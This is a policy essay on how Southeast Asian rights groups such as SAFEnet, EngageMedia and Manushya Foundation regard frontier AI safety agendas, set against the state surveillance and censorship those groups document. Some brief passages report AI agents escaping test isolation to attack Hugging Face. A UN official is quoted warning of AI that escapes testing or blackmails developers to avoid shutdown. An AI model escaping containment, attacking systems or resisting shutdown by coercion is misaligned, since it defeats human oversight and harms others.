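# How Southeast Asian rights groups view frontier AI safety agendas

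## Who are the region's rights groups, and which safety agendas do they face?

Since 2023, governments, AI companies and researchers, mostly in Europe and North America, have proposed ways to prevent severe harm from frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. Together these proposals form the frontier safety agenda. Many rights groups in Southeast Asia, meaning non-governmental organisations that defend human rights, began with press freedom, censorship or the prosecution of people for what they wrote online, and came to AI through that work. Critics of the agenda make two main complaints. The distraction argument is that attention to future catastrophe reduces action on harms already occurring. The developer-power argument is that frontier safety proposals give AI companies more authority over the rules that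 bind them.

Safety advocates and the region's rights groups start from different problems. Safety advocates, whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, typically worry about a future model so capable that its developers can no longer correct it or switch it off. When protests spread across Indonesia from 25 August 2025, the digital rights network SAFEnet recorded what happened to the protesters. VOI's *SAFEnet Reveals Findings Of Digital Repression In Demonstration In Indonesia* lists some of the six main events the network judged to be violations. In one, the authorities pursued Khariq Anhar, a student activist at Riau University, under the electronic information law. In another, someone circulated activists' WhatsApp numbers as those of members of parliament, which brought the activists spam and harassment.

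Amnesty International Thailand's *Being Ourselves Is Too Dangerous* (2024) reports that women and LGBTI rights defenders in Thailand face targeted digital surveillance and online harassment. Amnesty International Ireland says that over a dozen women activists were spied on with Pegasus and do not know exactly who holds their data. Pegasus is phone spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, which says it sells only to state agencies. This suggests that a government was responsible but does not prove which one.

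Neither case depends on frontier AI, since Pegasus exploits flaws in a phone's software and a prosecutor can charge a student without using an AI model. But the groups themselves connect AI to such cases. EngageMedia, a regional nonprofit, writes on its *Digital Rights in the Asia-Pacific (DRAPAC)* page that AI and other emerging technology are making surveillance and censorship worse.

They have also begun to count harms from AI. *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (Ramzy M., 2026), a SAFEnet position paper on how Indonesia should handle reports of AI incidents, cites a media-monitoring project. The project has logged at least 123 incidents since 2022, with 162 people affected. It relies on press coverage, so its total includes only incidents that journalists reported. The total also depends on a broad definition of an AI incident.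 Ramzy M. proposes that Indonesian law include any event in the life cycle of an AI system, from design to the procurement of supporting infrastructure, that directly or indirectly causes loss or violates human rights. The water shortages in Batam could qualify under that definition, though safety advocates would probably not list them first among AI's dangers. In 2024, residents there had running water for a few hours a day, while supply to the industrial complex that houses new data centres never stopped. The link between the shortages and the data centres rests on residents' reports.

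### The organisations

EngageMedia is an international group founded in 2005 as a platform for social-issue films, according to its *About* page. It now also campaigns for digital rights and secure technology, with staff in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand as well as outside the region. It convenes the Digital Rights Asia-Pacific Assembly (DRAPAC), whose four meetings, in Chiang Mai, Taipei, Kuala Lumpur and Manila, have drawn over 2,000 people in total.

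The Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network (SAFEnet) is based in Denpasar, Bali. SAFEnet's *About Us* (2020) counts 40 members in more than 20 cities, all in Indonesia despite the network's regional name, though it has partners elsewhere. Bloggers, journalists and activists founded it in 2013 because prosecutors were using the 2008 electronic information law against ordinary internet users. In 2018 it expanded its work to include internet access and online safety. The other Indonesian organisation, the Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy (ELSAM), is twenty years older. Privacy International describes it as a human rights organisation that works through policy and legal research, advocacy and training.

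In Malaysia, five journalists, writers and activists responded to the political crisis of 1998 by starting a website called *saksi*, Malay for "witness". It grew into the Centre for Independent Journalism (CIJ), which campaigns for media freedom and the right to information. *About CIJ* lists the Printing Presses and Publications Act and the Official Secrets Act among the laws the group wants repealed. Sinar Project, a more technical group, publishes open data to make Malaysia's parliament and government easier to scrutinise. OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, says on its *Sinar Project* page that the group has brought local communities across Southeast Asia into that work.

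The oldest of these groups is the Foundation for Media Alternatives, a Philippine organisation dating from 1987 that helps civil society organisations use communications technology for democratic ends. According to APC, an international network of such groups, the foundation has focused on digital technology since 1997. Manushya Foundation, which Emilie Palamy Pradichit founded in 2017, is a women-led feminist organisation that works with communities in Thailand and the wider region. It targets companies as well as states. After Facebook suspended the page of a Thai safe-abortion group in May 2025, Manushya Foundation campaigned under the slogan "Stop Techno-Colonialism".

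Two global organisations are relevant because they have staff in the region. Access Now defends digital rights, and Darika Bamrungchok leads its Southeast Asian policy work from Bangkok. Oxfam, best known for its work on poverty, has a Philippine affiliate, Oxfam Pilipinas, which helped launch a paper on digital rights in Manila in February 2026.

These people know one another well. Bamrungchok worked for Amnesty International Thailand and then EngageMedia before she joined Access Now, according to Access Now's *Darika Bamrungchok* page. The Centre for Independent Journalism and Sinar Project co-hosted the 2025 Kuala Lumpur assembly with EngageMedia and two other Malaysian groups, according to APC (2025). In March 2015, EngageMedia, Access Now (then called Access) and the Foundation for Media Alternatives ran a conference in Manila for over 600 people, according to Citizen Lab's *EngageMedia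 and partners organize RightsCon Southeast Asia*. So the alliance is years older than the public argument about extinction, and nobody built it to oppose AI safety. But because the groups are so close, similar statements from four of them may reflect one conversation among colleagues, which would be weaker evidence than four independent judgements.

AI Safety Asia works in the same countries as the rights groups, but it mainly does policy research, trains civil servants and promotes AI safety governance, rather than defending people against their governments. With the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, it published *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a survey of AI policy in 11 Southeast Asian countries that drew on six roundtables with officials, companies, academics and civil society. It calls for governments to pay more attention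 to AI safety and for ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to coordinate them. Some think-tank researchers also criticise the frontier safety agenda in words that a rights group might use, but they have no members to answer to and do not handle victims' cases, so their views cannot be taken as the groups' views.

### The frontier safety agenda

The agenda has four parts, of which the warnings are the best known. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building frontier models. Researchers had discussed the idea for years, but the public debate began with this statement.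 Extinction is one form of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The signatories did not explain how AI might cause this, how likely they thought it was or what governments should do. The lack of detail made the statement easy to sign but also difficult to respond to, particularly for an organisation used to arguing over the articles of a bill.

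The warnings have since become more frequent and the models much stronger. In May 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, cautioned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements were unreliable for tasks that take a skilled person more than 16 hours, a length that one Anthropic model had by then reached. METR (August 2026) also investigated an episode in July in which about 700 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a test, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode says little about the odds of extinction. It does make it harder to dismiss loss of control as a purely hypothetical worry. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took their warnings to the UN Security Council, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could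 be a risk to all...*

Governments took up the subject at a series of AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland is due to host in 2027. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, notes early complaints about how the organisers selected stakeholders and how few poorer countries took part.

The third part is safety institutes, public or publicly backed bodies that study advanced models and test them for dangerous abilities. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the Bletchley summit. In a typical test, the developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release and usually by voluntary agreement. The institute's staff then set the model tasks such as breaking into a computer network or helping with a biological weapon, try to get round its safeguards, and report their findings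 to the developer. These tests can show what a model is able to do, but the institutes don't decide whether a police force should use a given system on protesters, which is the question the region's rights groups usually ask.

The last part of the agenda is the developers' own safety frameworks. A company writes down in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests for them during development, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic published the first prominent example in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Most countries had no law requiring these frameworks, and companies can revise their own promises.

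### How far the agenda is "Northern"

Critics often call these safety agendas "Northern" or "Western". Okolo, writing as a fellow at Brookings, calls the dominant discourse "Western-centric" and says it often puts abstract future scenarios ahead of harms to marginalised communities. "Northern" is a fair description of where most of the proposals and their funding come from. The first summit, the first institutes and the best-known company frameworks were British or American, and American philanthropy funded much of the early research.

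It fits the people and governments involved less well. Singapore designated its own AI safety institute in 2024 and the next year hosted the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, and Chinese institutions have since formed a national safety association. Okolo herself mentions a frontier safety framework from G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and an Indian safety institute launched in January 2025. Chua and her colleagues name China alongside the United States and Europe as the powers that dominate conversations about AI safety. *Pemantauan Media 2025*, an EngageMedia report by the Indonesian observers Desyana and Nasution (2025), gives a similar list, describing growing pressure on Indonesia to adopt rules and AI systems from the European Union, the United States and China. For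 an activist in Jakarta, the relevant divide may be between countries that export AI and those that import it.

Funding does not cleanly separate the two sides either, because some of the region's rights groups also receive foreign money. Luminate, a philanthropic funder set up by eBay's founder, lists SAFEnet among the organisations it supports. Sinar Project's *Funding* page for 2020 records grants of about 171,000 US dollars and 29,000 euros, and none in Malaysian ringgit. Governments can already dismiss their critics as foreign-funded, and a rights group that attacked AI safety only for its foreign money would be open to the same charge.

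### Whose view is it?

Few direct statements on extinction come from the region, so it matters who is speaking. There are four kinds of relevant evidence, and they differ in strength.

The best guide to a group's position is its own statements, such as SAFEnet's findings on the 2025 protests. A coalition statement shows that each signatory could accept the wording, but not who drafted it or how much the subject matters to each signatory. Manushya, ELSAM, the Foundation for Media Alternatives and SAFEnet joined five other organisations in a statement on Indonesia's electronic information law. Oxfam's *Rights at the Core* (2026), the paper launched in Manila, assesses more than 16 ASEAN frameworks and documents and is harder to classify. Access Now, EngageMedia, FORUM-ASIA (an Asian human rights network), Oxfam and the Wikimedia Foundation developed it, and three of these five are global organisations.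 Oxfam's *ASEAN in the Digital Age* (2026) adds that groups across the region contributed, some through the Kuala Lumpur assembly. Ramzy M.'s paper on AI incidents is also hard to classify, because one person at SAFEnet drafted it with help from other groups and from a staff member of a German development programme.

Individuals who sign appeals speak only for themselves, even when, like the Philippine journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, they have more public influence than most of the organisations named above. The views of global organisations such as Amnesty International or Access Now are the weakest evidence of what the region thinks, even when someone in Bangkok or Manila wrote them, because these organisations' policies have to apply everywhere they work.

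Often a group has published nothing on extinction. It may have too few staff, consider the matter remote, or disagree but see no use in saying so, so its silence is not evidence that it either opposes or accepts the safety agenda.

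## Why is AI debated in terms of rights?

Debating AI in terms of rights means asking how it affects legally recognised human rights and who must answer for violations. Southeast Asian rights groups adopted this approach years before ChatGPT. In late 2019, EngageMedia began publishing a three-part series by Jun-E Tan, an independent researcher in Kuala Lumpur, on what AI might do to human rights in the region. According to APC, one article covered economic, social and cultural rights, and another covered civil and political rights, including the right to life. Tan described governments using AI to watch people, campaigns using it to sway voters with tailored messages, and propagandists using it to produce disinformation. She expected AI to get better at all of these. Tan was therefore already considering more capable AI, but her concern was people using it to do harm, whereas many safety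 advocates worry most about AI that nobody controls.

### What the groups have written

Tan then interviewed AI experts and academics for EngageMedia's report *AI Governance in Southeast Asia* (2021). She asked how civil society could "safeguard AI safety and security", a phrase that would fit easily into the frontier safety agenda, though her examples would not. EngageMedia summarised the report in a Jakarta Post article, *Rules for AI use needed in Southeast Asia's smart cities* (2022), where the main harm is surveillance through "smart city" projects, facial recognition and automated policing. At least seven countries in the region were using two or more of these, with technology from China and the United States. Tan gave governments a double responsibility because they regulate AI and also use it on the public. She wanted officials to find out whether people needed a system before installing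 it, and lawmakers to specify prohibited uses. The summary does not mention extinction or loss of control. The one large technical failure it mentions is the Facebook outage of October 2021, which disrupted online shopping and medical consultations across Asia.

Participants in the first DRAPAC assembly, held in Chiang Mai in May 2023, signed a much broader text. Manushya Foundation's *DRAPAC23 Participants Solidarity Statement* (2023) lists 77 organisations and 46 individuals, including EngageMedia, SAFEnet, Sinar Project and the Foundation for Media Alternatives. They complained of repressive governments, violence that silences people, misinformation, corporate control of personal data and the climate crisis. They asked for policies that "put people before profit and politics", and for justice for those harmed. They did not mention AI or extinction, but this cannot have been a reply to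 the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, which was published four days after the assembly closed on 26 May.

EngageMedia's *Imagining rights-respecting national AI governance in South and Southeast Asia* is more informative. It came out in mid-2023, when the extinction warnings were already news, but it does not mention existential risk. EngageMedia published it with the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, an American organisation that works on laws affecting civil society. The two organisations worried about facial recognition that misidentifies people and surveillance that frightens them into censoring themselves. Their most striking figure came from Wales, where a police system had wrongly flagged 2,297 people in 2,470 identifications, which suggests the region had few such figures of its own. They noted that human rights treaties bind states but not companies, and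 that the UN committees monitoring those treaties cannot enforce them. They therefore wanted national laws to specify who is liable when an AI system causes harm, since nobody can hold the system itself to account. They also advised lawmakers to treat AI as part of existing human rights problems rather than as a new, separate concern, which is the closest any of these documents comes to explaining why it does not discuss existential risk.

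By 2025 the groups were putting such demands to officials in person. Rochmah (2025), in *DRAPAC25*, describes a dialogue at the Kuala Lumpur assembly with the people handling AI policy for Malaysia and Indonesia. Civil society participants raised privacy, discrimination, threats to decent work, and data centres that compete with households for water during droughts. They stressed that states have great authority over AI because they buy, use and regulate it. Their six recommendations included an independent oversight body, risk assessments and a clear route to court. They also asked for human oversight of decisions, which in context seems to mean having a person check what an automated system decides about someone, rather than guarding against a loss of control over AI.

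Jamael Jacob, legal and policy adviser at the Foundation for Media Alternatives, gave the closing speech on the second day of DRAPAC26 in Manila in June 2026. He listed his worries as shrinking civic space, falling funding, digital authoritarianism, disinformation, mass surveillance, and "AI and all the uncertainties it brings" (Jacob, 2026, *Calling for "a resistant digital future" at DRAPAC26*, recorded by EngageMedia). That last phrase could include extinction, but he did not elaborate. He asked for resistance rather than any particular law, and ended by saying that human rights were at stake. Nisrina Nadhifah Rahman, who leads an Indonesian programme at the non-profit Humanis, wrote afterwards in IPS's *Respect Strength, Question Power* (2026) that the sessions she found most interesting treated AI as a political matter. She was concerned with whose knowledge developers collect and whose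 they ignore.

The Manila account that comes closest to frontier AI is by Basit (2026), a participant from Pakistan. Writing about spyware in *Battles of Imagination*, she foresaw attackers using AI to carry out intrusions and then delete the forensic evidence. Even in this scenario, people direct the AI. She proposed cheap forensic tools that small organisations could use to prove they had been attacked.

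These texts discuss AI mainly in terms of rights, and none mentions human extinction or AI that escapes human control. But they all come from EngageMedia or from people at meetings it convened, so they are weaker evidence about groups outside that network.

### Where the framing comes from

One explanation is that governments cause most of the harm that these groups record. ELSAM, the Foundation for Media Alternatives, Manushya Foundation and SAFEnet all worked on *Dawn of Digital Dictatorship*, a report by the ASEAN Regional Coalition to #StopDigitalDictatorship on how the region's governments use the law against online speech. Much of the equipment for digital repression has some connection to China, but *Southeast Asian Civil Society Organizations and Digital Rights* (2024) concludes that Southeast Asian governments, not Chinese actors, organise and carry out the repression. Human rights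 law is an obvious tool for a group whose usual opponent is a ministry, because states wrote it mainly to limit what they may do to people.

There is some circularity here, because a group founded to monitor censorship will mostly find censorship. *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a partly independent check. It analyses AI incidents in the region using a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Human rights, privacy and digital security were the most common themes. The database draws on news reports, so it has the blind spots of journalists rather than those of rights groups.

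Repression alone does not explain rights framing, though. In 2018 the American organisation Freedom House rated Vietnam's internet "Not Free" and those of the Philippines and Singapore "Partly Free", according to a chapter in *Exploring the Nexus between Technologies and Human Rights*. Yet the Philippines has a busier movement than Vietnam. Phet Sayo, EngageMedia's executive director, gave the country's long history of rights advocacy as a reason for meeting in Manila, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Digital rights advocates gather in PH, seek greater public role* (2026). The Vietnamese member of the coalition against digital dictatorship is Viet Tan, a pro-democracy party that works largely from exile. Repression gives people something to complain about, but if it is thorough enough it also removes the organisations that would complain. Singapore has far fewer digital rights groups than the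 Philippines, even though the two had the same rating.

Another possible reason is that human rights law lets activists turn to international bodies when their own courts fail. Basit reports from the Manila sessions that domestic courts in South and Southeast Asia often stall on spyware, approve it, or say there is not enough evidence. An activist can then write to a UN expert or brief the committee that reviews the government's record. APC teaches Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression, in its regional training. CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, includes a study that assesses court rulings in five Southeast Asian countries against international standards.

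These routes are not equally open. The Philippines has ratified the covenant and allows individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. Vietnam has ratified it but does not accept such complaints, and Singapore and Malaysia have not ratified it. Malaysian groups still talk about rights as readily as Philippine ones do, so access to the committee cannot be the reason. Domestic courts can also be useful. Basit describes a year of litigation in Thailand that identified 35 activists and academics as Pegasus targets and obliged NSO Group to hire local lawyers, although Bangkok's Civil Court had dismissed one activist's case against the company in November 2024 for lack of evidence.

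The movement's own history better explains why AI is debated in terms of rights. For *Digital Rights in Southeast Asia*, Tan (2019) held focus groups with digital rights advocates from Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines and the wider region. She sorted their concerns into four kinds: familiar rights such as free speech, exercised online; rights over personal data; access to the internet; and a say in how it is governed. Most of the work was on familiar rights, and a lack of technical skill was a major gap. An organisation with several lawyers and no engineers can critique a bill on online speech in a week, but it can't find out for itself whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, and would have to rely on the developer or a foreign institute.

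Funding reinforced these habits. EngageMedia and its American partner wrote their 2023 essay under Greater Internet Freedom, a programme funded by the US government. In Digital Rights Foundation's *Convening Declaration on a Just Digital Future*, activists from South and Southeast Asia ask donors for long-term, flexible funding and a share in setting priorities, which suggests that donors had been setting too many of them. But EngageMedia did different work with a grant from the Minderoo AI Challenge Fund, collecting stories about how AI affects informal workers in Asia. The language also stayed the same when money became scarcer. APC mentioned "diminishing resources" when it announced the 2026 assembly, and Jacob complained of funding cuts but still ended the speech on human rights. One speech is thin evidence, and people do not change how they think as soon as a grant ends, but it counts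 against the idea that donors alone keep the framing in place.

Tan's work shows that a background in digital rights doesn't fix how someone sees AI. By 2025 she was at Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank. *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* (Yeoh and Tan, 2025), which she co-wrote, argues for regional cooperation against AI risks that cross borders. That argument is much closer to the language of safety advocates. Her views may have changed, or a think tank may ask for different articles than a rights group does.

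Southeast Asia also mostly uses frontier models that companies elsewhere have built. Tan has argued more broadly that the region tends to consume technology rather than supply it. A group in Manila cannot inspect a training run in San Francisco, and its members cannot vote for the politicians who regulate it, but it can ask the Philippine police what they have bought. At two regional meetings in August 2025, including the Kuala Lumpur assembly, participants complained that tech companies and governments in rich countries control the cloud storage, undersea cables and AI models on which others depend. Dayal, who coordinates a global feminist alliance on digital rights, reports in *Reflections on AI and Digital Governence from Asia* (2025) that some called this a new colonialism.

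Countries that depend on imported AI do not have to debate it in terms of rights, though. Singapore also imports its most capable models, and its government took up AI safety. It chaired a session at the Bletchley Park summit, which Vietnam and Thailand did not attend, according to Brookings' *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*. Some models are also trained in the region. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* cites a June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation into Chinese engineers who took hard drives of training data to Malaysian data centres and trained AI models there on American chips that the United States does not allow China to buy. A Malaysian group could therefore ask about model training in its own country, but civil society in Kuala Lumpur raised the data centres' water use and unkept economic promises.

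ASEAN's AI guides are voluntary. ASEAN published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI in January 2025. The guide sets out seven principles, including transparency and fairness, but CSIS notes that it has no enforcement mechanism. Rights groups can point to treaties, which do bind the governments that ratify them. Tan had already argued, in work collected in EngageMedia's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in Southeast Asia*, that ethics guidelines can serve as window dressing and draw attention away from legal regulation. Malaysian groups made a similar complaint about their government's principles in Sinar Project's *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025).

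But the dates do not fit this explanation, since EngageMedia's series began more than four years before ASEAN published its guide. And binding rules have not changed how the groups talk. The Philippines still relies mainly on a strategy and Singapore on guidelines and a testing toolkit, but Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and Malaysia began consulting on a bill in July 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill*, 2026). ASEAN has been negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, and Liza Garcia, who runs the Foundation for Media Alternatives, told the Manila assembly that the region's peoples had been "left in the dark" about it. EngageMedia warned in its 2023 essay that governments had used Indonesia's electronic information law and Cambodia's social media rules to silence critics, and might do the same with AI laws.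 So the groups want binding law but also fear it, and they use a test from human rights law to tell good laws from bad ones.

### The rights test, applied to a case

The test comes from Article 19(3) of the covenant, and EngageMedia wants it applied to every AI bill as a minimum. A government that restricts a right must show that the restriction is allowed by law, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society. The law must be public and clear enough for people to know what officials may do. Necessity means that nothing less intrusive would achieve the aim. It also includes proportionality, so the damage to the right must not outweigh the benefit. Article 19 is about expression, but UN experts apply much the same test to limits on privacy.

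Singapore's contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, is a good test case. Launched in March 2020, it used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, and the government initially said the data would be used only to trace infections. EngageMedia recounts that in early 2021 the government admitted police could get the data for criminal investigations, then limited police access to serious crimes after a public backlash. The app did not depend on AI, but the same test would apply to a network of face-recognition cameras.

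The original arrangement does badly on legality. The police had a general legal power to demand data, but people had installed the app believing that only contact tracers would use their data, and they could not have known otherwise. In February 2021 parliament fixed most of this by listing seven kinds of serious offence, such as murder and kidnapping, for which the police could request the data. The aim is easy to accept, since investigating crime is a proper task for any state.

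Necessity is harder to establish, because the police would have to show in each investigation that witnesses, cameras or ordinary phone records would not be enough. Proportionality is also a problem, because the app held the contacts of most of the population, nearly all of whom were not suspected of anything. People who stopped using it because they distrusted the police would also have weakened the contact tracing that justified the app. Restricting police access to serious crimes makes it more proportionate, but does not settle whether the police needed the data in any given case. By this reasoning, the original arrangement fails the test and the later one may pass, depending on the investigation. Singapore has not ratified the covenant, so a critic can use the test as an argument but cannot expect a Singapore court to enforce it.

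An analyst estimating risk would have multiplied the probability of misuse by the damage it would do, and might well have found the total small, because the government knew of one case, a murder investigation, in which the police had used the data. The original arrangement still fails the rights test, which covers what the law lets officials do as well as what they have done so far. Unlike a risk estimate, the test also identifies who is accountable, here the police and the ministry that made the promise, and puts the burden of justification on them. It also suggests remedies, which a risk estimate does not, such as deleting the data or telling people who has looked at it.

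The test works poorly when there is no victim yet. Suppose a company trains a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, which a risk analyst can compare with the toll from road accidents or from another model. A rights lawyer has more trouble because nobody has restricted anyone's rights, so the government has nothing to justify. The covenant does not bind the company, and a person who complains to the UN Human Rights Committee must claim to be a victim, but the people most affected may not have been born.

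Human rights law has a partial answer. In 2018 the same committee said that governments must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private parties, and that a government can be in breach even if no one dies. On that view, a state might violate the right to life by letting a company train a dangerous model. But someone would still have to show that the threat was foreseeable, which requires an estimate of risk, so the rights test cannot replace that estimate for this kind of harm.

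The test is also hard to apply when a victim cannot prove anything, because it depends on somebody establishing what the state did. If Basit is right that attackers will use AI to erase their traces, a journalist may know that someone broke into her phone but have no evidence to show a court.

### Sovereignty, access and development

Southeast Asian governments usually prefer to frame AI in terms other than rights. Nachiappan (2026), in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*, describes countries in the region trying to benefit from AI while managing regulation, jobs and dependence on foreign technology. Participants in a policy discussion summarised in NUS's *Malaysia's Advancing AI Governance* (2026) wanted Malaysia to control its own data and to plan for computing power much as a country stockpiles critical resources. When they talk about sovereignty, they want to protect the country. Rights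 groups share some of the resentment of foreign dependence. Manushya Foundation's *Manushya at #DRAPAC2026* (2026) attacks "techno-colonialism", a complaint close to the Malaysian analyst Elina Noor's account of extraction, but it attacks digital authoritarianism in the same sentence. A government would probably describe moving its country's data home from California as sovereignty, but SAFEnet might call it surveillance, because the move puts the data out of an American company's reach and makes it easier for the local police to access.

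Affordable access is a more practical concern. In *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, Chan, a political economist at Georgetown University, argues that for most people in the region it matters less who builds the smartest model than whether they can afford and rely on a useful one. Chan worries about price, foreign governments cutting off supply, models that work poorly in Khmer or Burmese, and agencies that cannot switch supplier once they have built their systems around one. Chan notes that Chinese developers have strong reasons to keep prices low and release models that others can modify, but that their platforms raise worries about censorship. Someone concerned mainly with access might accept that trade-off more readily than a free-expression group would. Access and rights also overlap, since getting online at all was one of the four kinds of digital rights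 that Tan's advocates described.

Governments most often talk about development. Roupakia and her colleagues quote a projection that AI could add up to 950 billion US dollars to the region's output by 2030. At the Kuala Lumpur dialogue, the Malaysian official talked about tools for doctors and farmers, and the civil society participants replied that data centres had not brought the promised economic benefits. Rights groups do not reject development, and Tan's early series described what AI could do for health, education and food security. But they ask who bears the burdens. A government's report that a data centre raised national income may well be correct and still omit the households whose water supply suffered.

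These rival framings also give little attention to extinction. Ministers concerned with sovereignty and economists concerned with prices are about as far from the Center for AI Safety's statement as SAFEnet is. Rights framing therefore cannot be the whole reason why people in the region say so little about extinction.

### What the public thinks

The best regional data on public attitudes to AI date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They come from the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity. The poll surveyed over 125,000 people in 121 countries that year. Interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether it would "mostly help or mostly harm people in this country in the next 20 years".

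Roupakia and colleagues report that 33% of respondents in Southeast Asia expected AI mostly to help and 27% expected it mostly to harm. The share expecting it mostly to help was 39% worldwide and 57% in East Asia. Within Southeast Asia, about half of respondents in Vietnam (50%), Thailand (49%) and Singapore (48%) expected AI mostly to help, while in Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia more people expected harm than help. Across the region, 30% of women expected AI mostly to help, compared with 36% of men. This gap was 17 percentage points in Cambodia, 11 in Singapore and 10 in the Philippines, but Thailand had no measurable gap.

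In the same poll, 43% of people in Southeast Asia were "very worried" that someone could steal their personal information online, about twice the global figure. They were less hopeful about AI than people who were not worried. This fits the rights groups' emphasis on privacy, but it does not show that worry about data causes doubts about AI, since a general distrust of technology or institutions could produce both.

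Opinion may have changed a lot since then. Roupakia and her colleagues mention a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos in which around 80% of respondents in Indonesia and Thailand said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. In Indonesia, that looks like a reversal. But some of the difference probably comes from the question, because Ipsos asked about products people could already use, while Gallup had asked about thinking machines over the next 20 years. Gallup's question also did not separate extinction from unemployment or police surveillance, so someone who answered "mostly harm" might have meant any of them.

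The groups' views can also differ from public opinion. SAFEnet and the Foundation for Media Alternatives were not elected to represent the public, and groups that defend dissidents or minorities often have to take positions that most people do not share. Vietnam had the most hopeful public in the region in 2021, but that would hardly reassure a Vietnamese activist facing prison for a Facebook post.

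## Do extinction warnings distract from present state abuses?

Research for this report found no direct statement in English from a Southeast Asian rights group on human extinction or superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task). SAFEnet publishes much of its work in Indonesian, and other groups campaign in Malay, Filipino, Thai or Vietnamese, so a thorough search in those languages might well find one. Even in English, a remark in a webinar or a social media post would be easy to miss. This result therefore shows only that these subjects are not prominent in the groups' work.

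### Statements from the region

Manushya Foundation has come closest to arguing that extinction warnings distract from present abuses, by objecting to the word "risk". In February 2026 the OECD published guidance on how companies should check their AI business for harm to people. Linis-Dinco (2026), the foundation's digital rights adviser, replied in *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the foundation refuses to class human rights violations as risks. She argues that calling a violation a risk turns it into a probability that a company can manage or even accept. She cites cases that had already happened, in which the telecoms company Telenor handed the data of millions of customers in Myanmar to the military junta and other companies sold hacking tools to government clients in Indonesia and Thailand.

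She calls the alliance of big technology companies, armed forces and arms makers "the defining human rights crisis of our time". Taken literally, that ranks extinction below it. But she was responding to a guide for businesses and did not mention extinction, and her objection does not apply well to it. A company that describes a past handover of data as a probability is hiding something, but extinction has not happened, so it can only be described as a probability.

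The plainest warning from the region comes from the Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh, speaking for himself. He had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody should build a superintelligent machine. According to The Independent Singapore's *We have been warned*, Koh called the book "disturbing" and doubted that the industry would heed it.

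Third World Network, a Penang organisation that works mainly on development and trade, reported a similar warning in September 2026. According to *UN: Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat* (Raja, 2026), Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" if left unchecked. He said AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. The article is a news report, so it is evidence of Türk's view, not the network's. Still, the UN's most senior human rights official raised extinction-scale danger in the same speech as AI's effects on jobs and democracy, which makes it hard to argue that the subject lies outside human rights work.

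Extinction warnings have also appeared in the Indonesian press. The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) is a French news agency's report on an open letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. The same newspaper's *How to stop the AI-pocalypse* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The commentary favours restraint but raises the concern that no company will slow down alone while its rivals keep going. Neither article reports what Indonesia's rights groups believe.

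Other writers discuss equally sweeping changes in terms of work, wealth and language. Aliran, a Malaysian reform group, published an article by a speaker at a Bangkok conference on AI and human rights. The speaker expects shifts that may exceed the Industrial Revolution, with jobs disappearing and wealth concentrating in fewer hands. In *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, one of the main questions is whether AI built elsewhere will understand Southeast Asia's languages and cultures.

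The groups' stated views may also be out of date. Manushya's statement dates from April 2026 and the Manila assembly's from June, so neither could have responded to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

### The Bletchley letter

The best-known version of the distraction complaint is an open letter to Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, published on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed it, and the full text is on the website of the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. The signatories objected that the summit was closed to outsiders and "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks from frontier AI, which they called remote. They contrasted these with harms people already suffer, such as losing a job because of an algorithm's decision or being refused a loan because of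 a postcode. They also listed authoritarian biometric surveillance and predictive policing, the harms closest to the work of Southeast Asian groups.

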